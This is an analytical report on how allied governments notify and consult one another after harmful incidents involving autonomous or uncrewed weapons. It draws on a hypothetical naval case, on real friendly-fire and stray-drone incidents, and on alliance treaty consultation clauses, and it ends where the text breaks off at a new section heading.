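# How allies consult and notify one another after incidents involving autonomous weapons

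## The problem: one ally's machine fires and the others inherit the crisis

States in a military alliance share one another's emergencies, and they usually agree to keep each other informed and to talk before they act together. Many also have arrangements with adversaries, such as hotlines, to stop an accident from turning into a war. Weapons that can select and attack targets without human involvement make both kinds of arrangement harder to use, because a government may have to answer for an attack that nobody in its armed forces decided on at the time.

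In a hypothetical case, three allies, A, B and C, patrol a strait as one naval force under one commander. Ally A has brought armed uncrewed boats, which its officers have set to engage small craft that approach the force at speed. Radar on Ally B's frigate, a few miles away, feeds the boats' targeting system. Ally C has no ships out that night, but the boats sailed from its port. Shortly after 3 a.m., one of the boats sinks a patrol vessel from a coastal state that is not at war with any of the allies, killing eleven sailors. By 4 a.m., the coastal state has announced that it holds the whole force responsible and will strike it at dawn unless the ships leave.

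Nobody in the force knows why the boat fired. Its software may have misclassified the patrol vessel's turn as an attack run. Ally B's radar may have given the wrong position for the vessel, or an intruder may have inserted false data into the network. The patrol vessel may also have really been attacking. The three governments cannot wait for a full answer before deciding whom they must tell, whom they must ask before anyone escalates, how long they should wait, and what evidence they should require.

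The sinking is an autonomous incident, meaning an unintended or unexplained harmful event in which an autonomous or uncrewed system may have played a part. The definition includes "may" because the cause is usually in dispute in the first hours. The sinking is also a strategically significant event, meaning one that could lead states towards war or nuclear alert if they misread it. If an uncrewed boat rammed the harbour wall in Ally C's port, that would be an autonomous incident but not a strategically significant event.

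### Telling, asking and agreeing

Notification means telling another state that something has happened or is about to happen, with no duty to hear its views. If Ally A sends out the position of the sinking at half past three and says it is investigating, it has notified everyone on the list. Consultation means exchanging views with allies before a decision, without giving them a veto. Consent means a second state's agreement, which is required before the action may go ahead. Ally C's consent might be required for any further sortie from its port, depending on what the two governments agreed when the boats arrived.

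Consultation and consent are easy to confuse in NATO, the alliance of European and North American states, because its members use the same meetings for both. NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* (2025) describes consultation as the stage at which members exchange views and information before they agree on anything. Under Article 4 of the founding treaty, a member that thinks its security is under threat can request consultations, as Poland did after a drone incident in September 2025. CP24's *Explaining NATO's Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025) points out that these talks have no automatic military or political consequences. NATO makes joint decisions by consensus, so a single member can block action by the alliance as a whole, but that does not by itself stop another member from acting with its own forces. Ally A could listen to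 B and C, fully meet a duty to consult, and then order a strike that both had argued against.

### Stopping a missile and striking back

Suppose the coastal state fires two missiles at Ally B's frigate before dawn. Shooting them down is interception, which means stopping an incoming weapon or craft rather than striking back at whoever sent it. The captain does not need to confer with anyone first, because he or she will almost certainly hold delegated authority, which is permission given in advance for a commander or machine to act without asking again.

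Bombing the shore battery that launched the missiles is an escalatory response, meaning one that goes beyond interception and increases the scale of the violence, spreads it to new places or changes its kind. Here, it extends the fighting from the sea to the coastal state's territory. A consult-before-escalate rule commits a country to consult its allies before a response that would widen or intensify a conflict. The rule would cover bombing the battery but leave the frigate free to defend itself.

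The boundary is not always that clear. If another of Ally A's boats sinks a second patrol vessel that was closing on the frigate, the force has stopped an incoming craft but also killed more of the coastal state's sailors. The coastal state is unlikely to regard this as mere interception.

### Time and evidence

Decision time runs from when a government or commander learns of an event to the last moment they can still choose a response. The captain with missiles in the air may have a minute or two, while the three governments have a couple of hours before the ultimatum expires at dawn. A minimum assessment window is an agreed period during which allies must check evidence and hold off any escalatory response. The window has to fit inside the decision time, so it could apply to the raid on the battery but hardly to the defence of the frigate.

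Allies are slow to reach joint decisions even without AI. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes this to each government having its own interests and domestic public, and predicts that AI will leave allies less time to bargain.

How the allies would use the time depends on shared verification, which means testing the same evidence by agreed standards to establish what happened and who caused it. In the strait, most of the evidence is on Ally A's computers, and Ally A has reasons not to share it. According to *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, states commonly give one another finished intelligence reports with the technical detail removed, because raw data can expose what their sensors can and cannot do. Such a report is of little use to an ally that wants to check the conclusion itself.

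Allies may also disagree about how much to trust a machine's records. The same article cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of respondents in Japan trusted artificial intelligence, against 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey. These figures are old and cover the general public, so they are weak evidence of how an admiral or a minister would react. Still, they are a reason not to assume that three governments would interpret the same log in the same way.

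### Autonomous weapons and AI decision support

One of the first things Allies B and C would want to learn from Ally A's records is whether a person decided to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds two qualifications. A human may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, provided that it can work without human input. The weapon also need not contain AI, which is why some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

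On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts adopted, by consensus, a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its main criterion is whether a system is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, when its operator does not intervene. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) finds that the text leaves key questions open.

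In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair explains that a system still falls within the characterisation if people set only a category of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that category to engage. Ally A's officers set only a category when they set the boats in the strait to engage small fast craft. The case would be different if the officers had themselves identified a particular formation as the target.

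This wording is a working description and is not binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the wider UN talks, which ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries had wanted binding law quickly, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The wording is also narrower than allies need, since a boat that crippled a patrol vessel without killing anyone could cause a similar crisis.

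AI decision support is software that analyses data or proposes targets while a human authorises the strike. It can flag a suspicious track, forecast where an enemy unit will move, or recommend a target and a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun say autonomous weapons are used only when a military carries out an attack, whereas staff can also use decision support earlier, to draw up target lists, and later, to assess the damage.

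Errors also lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That safeguard is weaker than it sounds because people tend to trust an automated system's output over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias.

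The same weapon can fall on either side of the line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode in which the operator engages the target and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system does so independently. Allies therefore learn very little from the weapon's name after an incident. They need to know which mode it was in and who chose that mode. If an officer approved the shot, they also need to know what was on the screen and how long the officer had to look at it. The wreck looks the same to the coastal state in all of these cases.

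### How an alliance spreads the incident

The promise of mutual defence is the most obvious way one ally's incident can draw in the others. NATO's version is in Article 5, which CEPA's *A Neglected Younger Sibling NATO's Article 4* calls the alliance's keystone. If the coastal state hits Ally B's frigate, B may call on A and C for help, so a fault in A's boat could lead to a request for C's troops. Governments have long feared being drawn into conflicts this way. Scholars of alliances describe states as worried both that their allies will abandon them and that they will be "chain-ganged" into wars they did not want.

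Bases can also draw allies into the crisis, even those that sent no forces. The boat took on fuel and ammunition at Ally C's port, so the coastal state could treat the port as a target. C's voters may never have accepted such weapons. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey in which 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. South Korea and Germany together hosted more than 60,000 American troops when the article appeared, and it suggests that either government might object to an ally's use of such weapons from its soil.

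In a combined force it can even be unclear whose machine fired. Sari describes networks in which one sensor captures the data, an analytical engine processes it and a weapon acts on the result, with the parts changing roles as circumstances change. EJIL: Talk! asks where such a weapon system begins and ends. Among allies the question is also political, because the parts may belong to different states. Bad data from one member can spread through everyone's operations, and *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* expects rivals to tamper with data where the safeguards are weakest. Ally B's radar helped to aim the shot in the strait, and B might be preparing to criticise A in public before it finds that out.

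The opposing coastal state sees one formation with one commander, and it may not know or care whose boat fired. If it wants to retaliate with little risk or effort, the nearest or weakest member of the force is a more attractive target than the one responsible.

Ally A can say that the boat malfunctioned, but it is uncertain whether that would help. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* finds that when a state blames an attack on a flawed algorithm, existing doctrine and law give leaders almost no guidance on whether to respond to the machine's action as they would to a crew's. Allies B and C stake their credibility on A's explanation if they repeat it before checking it, but if they stay silent, the coastal state may conclude that the explanation is false.

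### Rules between allies and rules between adversaries

"Consult before escalate" describes a kind of rule. No agreement of that name appears to exist, and no single set of rules covers the whole night in the strait. Governments made the existing rules separately, some with allies and some with adversaries.

The rules between allies mainly cover joint decisions and consultation over threats. Adversaries usually rely on confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as hotlines or advance notice, that lower the risk of war by misunderstanding. A 2021 publication by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example. Lawfare, a legal commentary site, links the renewed interest in such measures to the political difficulty of making treaties.

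Uncrewed systems fit poorly into these older rules. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft, which would have broken the Incidents at Sea agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", but only as an example of what states could negotiate. Such an agreement might also fail when states most needed it, since scenario exercises reported by War on the Rocks indicate that confidence-building measures may not hold in a full-blown crisis.

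The two sets of rules can also work badly together. Suppose Ally A and the coastal state do have a hotline. The coastal state would then send its warning about dawn to A's capital, along with whatever it was willing to disclose about the patrol vessel's course and orders. Ally B, whose frigate is the nearest target, would learn only what Ally A chose to pass on.

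## Which events count as autonomous incidents

Real incidents between friendly states rarely look like the one in the strait, where an armed boat picked its own target. In 2003 an American missile crew shot down a British jet after the crew's computer labelled it as a missile. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti pilot appears to have shot down three American jets. From the same month, Ukrainian drones strayed into Finland and the Baltic states. In each case a government needed to hear quickly from a friendly state what had happened, but nobody has shown that a machine chose the target. A duty to report only once allies knew that a machine had decided to attack would therefore have covered none of these incidents.

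### The British Tornado, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system, and this battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that the radar display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

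The error started in Patriot's software, which classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

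The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have prevented the mistake. It sends a radio query, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know their aircraft wasn't replying. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the missile battery had not loaded it.

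The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They checked for a reply, received none and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The US Army had trained such crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

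People made the decision to fire, so the Patriot was working that night more like decision support than an autonomous weapon. The board listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it used the word in an older military sense, for a battery operating without its full link to headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

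The two allies investigated in parallel and shared evidence openly, with the RAF board receiving the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. The public findings came out only in May 2004, almost 14 months after the deaths, and differed in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament on the same day that no single cause was to blame. Five of the RAF board's eight contributory factors concerned the Patriot battery, its software or its crew's procedures.

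The British summary does not include the time of the first American message to the RAF. That message mattered more to other pilots than the eventual findings did, because the Patriot batteries stayed in action. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

### Three American jets over Kuwait, 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Iran had been firing missiles and drones at Gulf states, and the day before, one of its drones had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

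Kuwait's defence ministry announced that it had confronted hostile aerial targets around dawn. According to the defence publisher Janes, it then said that "several" American aircraft had crashed and that their crews were safe, but gave no further details. Later that day, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" and added that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. These were public statements, and the two militaries had presumably been in contact sooner.

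"Air defenses" could have meant a ground-based missile battery or a fighter. By 3 March, people familiar with the episode were telling reporters that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said one pilot fired three missiles at the American aircraft soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Janes said the claim that a single fighter was responsible was uncorroborated.

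Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, cites US Congressional Research Service data that list all three jets as friendly-fire losses, but describes the investigation as unfinished on 24 September, almost seven months after the event. The public still did not know why the F-15Es had been mistaken for enemy aircraft. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the episode was "perplexing", since allied pilots learn to query an unknown aircraft's transponder first and then, if there is no friendly reply, to identify it by sight.

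If the reports about the pilot are right, the pilot misjudged what they saw and no autonomous weapon was involved. American commanders still needed much the same information as after a software fault. They had to establish whether Iran had shot the jets down and whether Kuwaiti forces might fire on other American aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed that day that Iran had not shot down the jets. Kuwait's military said that "joint technical measures" had followed but did not explain them.

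### Ukrainian drones over Finland and the Baltic states, 2026

Ukraine, a NATO partner but not a member, caused emergencies for the alliance when its drones strayed. The drones that led Poland to request consultations in 2025, by contrast, were Russian.

Ukraine had stepped up long-range attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports, and the flight path runs close to the borders of Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Officials said that people chose the targets in Russia and set the routes, and that some of the drones then went astray. On 25 March, one drone hit the chimney of an Estonian power station and another crashed in Latvia, according to Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026). Finland sent up fighters on 29 and 30 March and identified one of the drones as a Ukrainian AN-196, and Kyiv apologised.

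The worst political damage came in Latvia. On 7 May a drone exploded at an oil storage site in the Rezekne region, damaging four empty tanks. *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) says that Latvian officials avoided publicly confirming the drones' origin for several days, although they reportedly had evidence of it. Ukraine eventually said that the drones were its own and apologised again. By then Prime Minister Evika Silina had complained that the armed forces were too slow to deploy anti-drone systems, and the defence minister, Andris Spruds, had resigned. Spruds' party left the coalition and Silina resigned on 14 May. The drones set off the collapse but were not its only cause, because the coalition was already divided over national security.

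Communication worked much better on 19 May. Latvia detected a drone first and warned Estonia. *Ukraine Apologizes After Estonian Jets Down Drone Diverted Into NATO Airspace* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) reproduces a post in which Estonia's defence ministry later thanked Latvia for "early info". Estonian forces were already tracking the drone when it crossed from Russia at around noon. According to *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026), a Romanian F-16 on a training flight destroyed it with a single missile at 12:14. The jet came from an air base in Lithuania, so four NATO members contributed to the interception, about a quarter of an hour after the drone crossed the border.

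The speed depended on existing arrangements. LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026) quotes Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister at the time, explaining that the three Baltic states share airspace surveillance. Ukraine's defence minister apologised to Pevkur the same day. Ukraine's foreign ministry apologised publicly and offered to send experts to help establish the facts of each case, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises over drone incidents in Estonia* (2026).

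Ukraine and the Baltic governments blamed Russian jamming. Estonia's military reported jamming and false GPS signals at the time of the 19 May incident, which reasonably supports this explanation. Ukraine also claims that Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose, but the evidence for this is mainly Ukrainian statements. Russia would have reason to jam drones near its ports even if it did not intend to send them into NATO countries.

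According to AP's *NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone*, Russia's foreign intelligence service alleged on the day of the shootdown that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic countries, and warned Latvia that NATO membership would not protect it from "just retribution". Latvia and Ukraine denied the allegation. A stray drone could thus have become strategically significant if Russia had treated its route as proof of an attack from Latvian soil.

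NATO jets shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June and one more on 14 August. The Latvian National Armed Forces also linked the June incursion to Russian electronic warfare in *Allied fighters shoot down foreign drone in Latvian airspace* (2026). On the night of 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace and three countries told residents to take shelter, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Jets tried twice to shoot down one of the drones over Lithuania but failed.

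Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), published on 2 December, gives the newest count, which covers only Estonia. Defence Minister Martin Herem said the 39 entries occurred on 12 days and six drones fell on Estonian territory. Novaya Gazeta Europe's earlier *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers all three Baltic countries from January 2025 to 21 May 2026. The two figures cannot be combined because the earlier one counts episodes rather than individual drones and includes Russian drones.

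### Three ways to define the incident

Allies could define an autonomous incident by its cause (a machine decided to attack), by loss of control (a weapon stopped doing what its operators intended), or by its effect (something harmful happened and nobody could yet explain it). The table applies each definition to the three cases and to the hypothetical boat.

| Incident | Cause: the machine decided | Loss of control | Effect: unexplained harm |
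|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No. The computer misclassified the jet, but the crew fired | No. The battery did what its crew told it to do | Yes |
| F-15Es, 2026 | No, if a pilot fired | No | Yes |
| Ukrainian drones, 2026 | No. People chose the targets | Yes if jamming diverted them, no if someone entered the wrong route | Yes if they cause damage, doubtful if they only cross a border |
| Boat in the strait | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

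Defining the incident by cause is usefully narrow, because it covers what is new about these weapons and leaves ordinary accidents to ordinary procedures. But it excludes the Tornado case, where faulty software was part of the problem. Allies could widen the definition to any case in which a machine's output contributed to the harm, but almost every modern shot relies on a computer, and a fighter pilot's radar display would probably qualify.

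Allies could also list in advance the weapons that are capable of acting alone. The UN experts' characterisation of September 2026 uses the word "capable". Patriot would be on the list because it has an automatic firing mode, so the Tornado incident would have counted without anyone having to establish whether a person or the system fired. The list would not have covered the Ukrainian drones, at least as officials describe them.

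Defining an incident as a loss of control would miss one of the most important kinds of failure, though it sounds closer to what people fear. The boat in the strait may have followed its settings exactly. If the patrol vessel was only turning, the settings were bad and the result was terrible, but nobody had lost control of the boat in any technical sense.

This definition does have one advantage for early warning. The operator may be the first to know that a weapon has gone astray, and could warn a neighbour before it causes harm. If Ukrainian operators could tell that a drone had left its route, they might be able to warn Estonia before radar detected it. Such warnings could have serious drawbacks, however. Herem said that thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia during the period. Ukraine would also have lost contact with many that Russia shot down, and could not always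 have told them apart from those heading for Estonia. It would also have had to disclose details of attacks still in progress.

The effect-based definition covers all three real cases if "harmful" includes a serious danger of harm. Most of the drones that entered Estonian airspace stayed for a few minutes and damaged nothing, but neighbouring countries would still want to know about an armed drone over a town.

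The definition introduced with the strait case narrows this one to events in which an autonomous or uncrewed system may have been involved. The Tornado incident fits, as do those in which drones caused damage. The Kuwait incident fitted on 2 March, because "air defenses" might have meant a ground battery working in an automatic mode. A day later suspicion had moved to a pilot, and if that suspicion is correct, the incident no longer fits. The presence of Iranian drones nearby should not be enough to include it, or nearly every clash in that war would count.

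Kuwait could have reported the event on the first day as a possible autonomous incident and corrected the report on the second, with little harm done. A duty to notify that began only once someone had confirmed autonomy would never have applied, so the United States would have had no right under it to be told anything.

### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

The main argument for tying the duty to notify to an incident's effects is that outsiders cannot tell in the first hours whether a weapon acted autonomously. They see wreckage, a radar track or a missing aircraft. In Latvia, the public did not learn for days whose drones had crashed. Estonian authorities found drone wreckage near the village of Aakre on 24 August and still did not know in December when the drone had arrived. They also had no confirmed explanation for a drone that had reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing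 Lithuania and Latvia.

Formal inquiries are far slower. Britain's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists a 2003 case in which an American A-10 aircraft attacked British vehicles and killed a soldier. The British inquiry took 14 months, partly because officials chose to wait for the American report.

Unlike an outsider, Ally A can check within minutes which mode its boat was in, so a duty based on cause could require A to check and report. But A would then be deciding whether its own duty applied, at a moment when admitting a machine's error could be embarrassing or legally damaging. The operator can also be mistaken in good faith, as the Patriot crew was in 2003 when it believed it was firing at a missile.

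Even a single armed force can need days to identify the cause of an incident. An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and two days later CENTCOM gave a preliminary cause, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An ally could not have told from that phrase whether the other aircraft was crewed, though there is no particular reason to think it was uncrewed.

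The Latvian National Armed Forces say they send alerts to the public's mobile phones even when they have not confirmed a border violation, because a drone can change course very quickly. A first report to allies could work the same way. It would state what happened, where, and whether the weapons involved were still active, and leave the cause for later. Existing crisis agreements differ on how many hours a state should have to send such a report.

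The objection that allies would receive too many such reports has some force. *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten* (Tricarico, 2026) says that warning apps in the Baltic states were going off almost every day in June 2026. *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on 11 November, besides the drones, there were dozens of sightings of suspected weather balloons moving from Belarus towards NATO's border. Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so the new sensors it wants would detect more of them. Duty officers who receive many harmless alerts may start to skim them and miss a serious one.

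Allies could avoid much of the problem by reporting each event rather than each object. Estonia's 39 drones came on 12 days over about eight months, so counting each day as one event would mean roughly one report every three weeks. Shared surveillance can relay routine tracks without an official writing a message. Allies could then reserve urgent reports for cases where someone has died, a weapon has hit friendly forces, or another state is threatening to respond. The Tornado and F-15E incidents would have qualified immediately.

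The Rezekne explosion is harder to classify. It damaged four empty oil tanks, which would rank low on any scale of physical harm, but a week later Latvia's prime minister had resigned. Ukraine, judging from a distance, could easily have rated the incident minor. The state where the harm occurs is better placed to judge how serious an incident is, so it should be able to demand a report even when the damage falls below the agreed threshold.

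## Consultation: what allies have promised one another

An ally that receives a report of an incident still has to find out how the others plan to respond. Most alliance treaties have a consultation clause, usually a sentence or two long. These clauses oblige governments to consult when one of them feels threatened. They do not clearly oblige a government to consult before it strikes back, and they do not require anyone to wait until consultations end.

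### The clauses in five treaties

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO in 1949, is the best known promise to consult. Members "will consult together" whenever any of them thinks that the "territorial integrity, political independence or security" of any member is threatened. The member that asks does not have to prove the threat or be the one in danger. If the three allies in the strait belonged to NATO, Ally C could ask for consultations about the ultimatum to Ally B's frigate, even if Ally A preferred to keep the matter quiet. The wording does not limit the article to threats that enemies start, so C could also ask because it feared that A's boats would bring a strike on its port.

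ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, has almost the same wording in Article III but covers only threats in the Pacific. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, so the clause no longer applies among all three.

The 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea is narrower. Under Article II, the two governments consult when either thinks that "external armed attack" threatens the independence or security of one of them. If a faulty American drone boat rammed a South Korean pier, few lawyers would call that an external armed attack, but a third country's threat to retaliate against South Korea would qualify. In the same article, the two governments agree to take measures to implement the treaty "in consultation and agreement", which is closer to requiring consent than anything in the NATO or ANZUS clauses. But that sentence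 is mainly about preparing a common defence, and it would be a stretch to read it as giving Seoul a say over every American strike.

Under Article IV of their 1960 treaty, the United States and Japan meet from time to time to discuss how the treaty is working, and either government can also request talks when something threatens Japan's security or peace in the Far East. The regular talks are useful for awkward incidents because officials who are already meeting can raise one without declaring a crisis.

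Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in 2024 that sets a higher threshold for consultation but requires it sooner. Under Article 3, if one of them faces a direct threat of armed aggression and either requests consultations, both must open them without delay to coordinate their positions and agree on practical help.

| Treaty and clause | Trigger | Who may ask | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
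| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 4 | A member thinks any member's territory, independence or security is under threat | Any member | None | Discussion, possibly a joint decision |
| ANZUS, Article III | The same, but only in the Pacific | Any party | None | Discussion |
| US–South Korea, Article II | Either thinks external armed attack threatens one of them | Either party | None | Discussion, with joint measures by agreement |
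| US–Japan, Article IV | A threat to Japan or to peace in the Far East, besides regular talks | Either party | None | Discussion |
| Russia–North Korea, Article 3 | A direct threat of armed aggression against one of them | Either party | "Without delay", but no number of hours | Talks on positions and practical help |

All five clauses apply when an ally is threatened, and none mentions an ally's own plan to attack somebody. Governments have not behaved as if Article 4 requires them to consult before retaliating, although a strict reader could argue that it does, because a government planning to retaliate must believe its security is under threat. By NATO's count, members had invoked the article only nine times up to September 2025, and in practice consultations begin when a member asks for them. An ally cannot ask about a raid it has not heard of, so consultation depends on notification.

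Some allies have made stricter promises about nuclear weapons and the use of bases.

### How NATO consults

A NATO member that wants consultations brings its request to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, which the Secretary General chairs. Every member keeps a permanent delegation at the headquarters in Brussels, so ambassadors can meet at short notice and often already know one another's positions.

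The Council usually needs a common account of what happened before it can have a useful discussion. When Estonia asked for consultations in September 2025, the alliance's top military commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), briefed the ambassadors. According to NATO's statement on the meeting, three armed Russian MiG-31s had spent over ten minutes in Estonian airspace before allied jets escorted them out. Such a briefing matters more after an incident that nobody can explain, because it may be the only version of events that all 32 governments hear at the same time.

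Members then give their views. The alliance can act only if all of them agree. They may settle for a public statement, or do nothing beyond the discussion.

Past requests have led to different results. Türkiye asked for help in February 2003, ahead of the war in neighbouring Iraq, and NATO ran a defensive operation in Türkiye from the end of that month until early May. In October 2012 Türkiye requested talks after Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians. It did not ask for Patriot missiles until seven weeks later, and NATO then agreed to send them. In July 2015 it called a meeting partly to inform allies of measures it was already taking against terrorism.

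NATO uses the word "consultation" loosely, to cover both exchanges of opinion and announcements of decisions that governments "have already taken or may be about to take". Announcing a decision already made is notification. Ally A could tell the Council at 5 a.m. that its bombers were in the air, and the meeting might still be recorded as a consultation. A consult-before-escalate rule would therefore have to require a government to tell its allies about a strike while it can still change its mind.

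### Talking without having to wait

Polish and Dutch fighters shot down Russian drones over Poland on 10 September 2025, before NATO ambassadors met. Waiting would have been unreasonable, since the pilots were intercepting drones. But Article 4 does not distinguish between shooting down a drone and bombing its launch site, and it would not have stopped Poland from doing either, because it does not require allies to hold off acting while they consult. It also sets no point after which a government could say it had consulted enough. The Week's *What led to Poland invoking NATO's Article 4* notes that the consultations have no time limit.

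Article 5, the mutual defence clause, leaves governments similar freedom. Once an armed attack on a member has occurred, each ally must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. One government might send a squadron and another medical supplies. The ANZUS and South Korean treaties likewise leave each party to meet the common danger through its own constitutional processes. Under the Russian–North Korean treaty, by contrast, if an armed attack puts one party in a state of war, the other must provide military and other assistance with all the means it has.

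Allies can invoke Article 5 without first invoking Article 4, as Bob Deen, an analyst at the Clingendael think tank in The Hague, explains in Associated Press' *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* (2025). They have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and did so without invoking Article 4.

Allies deliberately kept the freedom to act before consulting. In April 1954 Canada proposed a resolution encouraging governments to bring more of their foreign policy to the Council. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported it only within "the bounds of common sense". He argued that a country with worldwide interests could not consult every time, and that acting mattered more than talking when a crisis broke without warning. Two years later Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without consulting Washington.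 According to NATO, the split that followed pushed members to put political consultation into practice. They consulted more often but did not add a waiting period to the treaty.

NATO says governments could still raise Dulles's reservation today. Fast weapons make it more persuasive because they leave less time to talk, but they also weaken it because a government that acts within minutes is more likely to be acting on a machine's mistake.

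### From incident to meeting

The Council met four times between September 2025 and November 2026 over Russian aircraft, drones or missiles in allied airspace, and two of those were formal Article 4 meetings.

| Incident | Council meeting | Time elapsed | Formal Article 4 meeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drones over Poland, 10 September 2025 | 10 September 2025 | Same day | Yes, at Poland's request |
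| Russian jets over Estonia, 19 September 2025 | 23 September 2025 | 4 days | Yes, at Estonia's request |
| Several incidents in Poland, Romania and elsewhere, including a missile crash on 30 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 13 days from the missile crash, less from later incidents | No |
| Russian missiles and at least one drone in Poland, 20 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 3 days | No |

NATO (2026) describes the August meeting as a discussion of recent airspace violations in Poland and Romania and of other drone incidents. *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence of Russia's Increasing*, an article in the defence newsletter Großwald, reports that a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile came down at Tarnawa-Kolonia on 30 July.

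These intervals mostly reflect how urgently governments wanted to meet, and are a poor guide to how fast the Council could meet if it had to. In the quickest case, Associated Press reports, the ambassadors held the consultations within one of their regular meetings, which partly explains the speed. The Estonian and November intervals both included a weekend, but governments lost little by waiting until after it, because the jets had already left Estonia and the weapons had already landed in Poland. If the MiGs had stayed, or if Estonia had wanted to fire at an airfield inside Russia, the ambassadors would presumably have met that night.

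The table also leaves out what happened before the ambassadors met, when officers and ministers were calling one another and allied aircraft were already flying. Allies may also meet before they have reached a conclusion. After the same-day meeting in September 2025, Secretary General Mark Rutte said it was not yet clear whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland deliberately, according to Belga's *Poland triggers NATO Article 4 as Rutte condemns Russia's "reckless" behaviour*. Two days later, while Russia's intent was still uncertain, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, a defensive operation to strengthen its eastern flank. The allies would probably have found it much harder to agree on retaliation.

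### Missiles in Poland, November 2026

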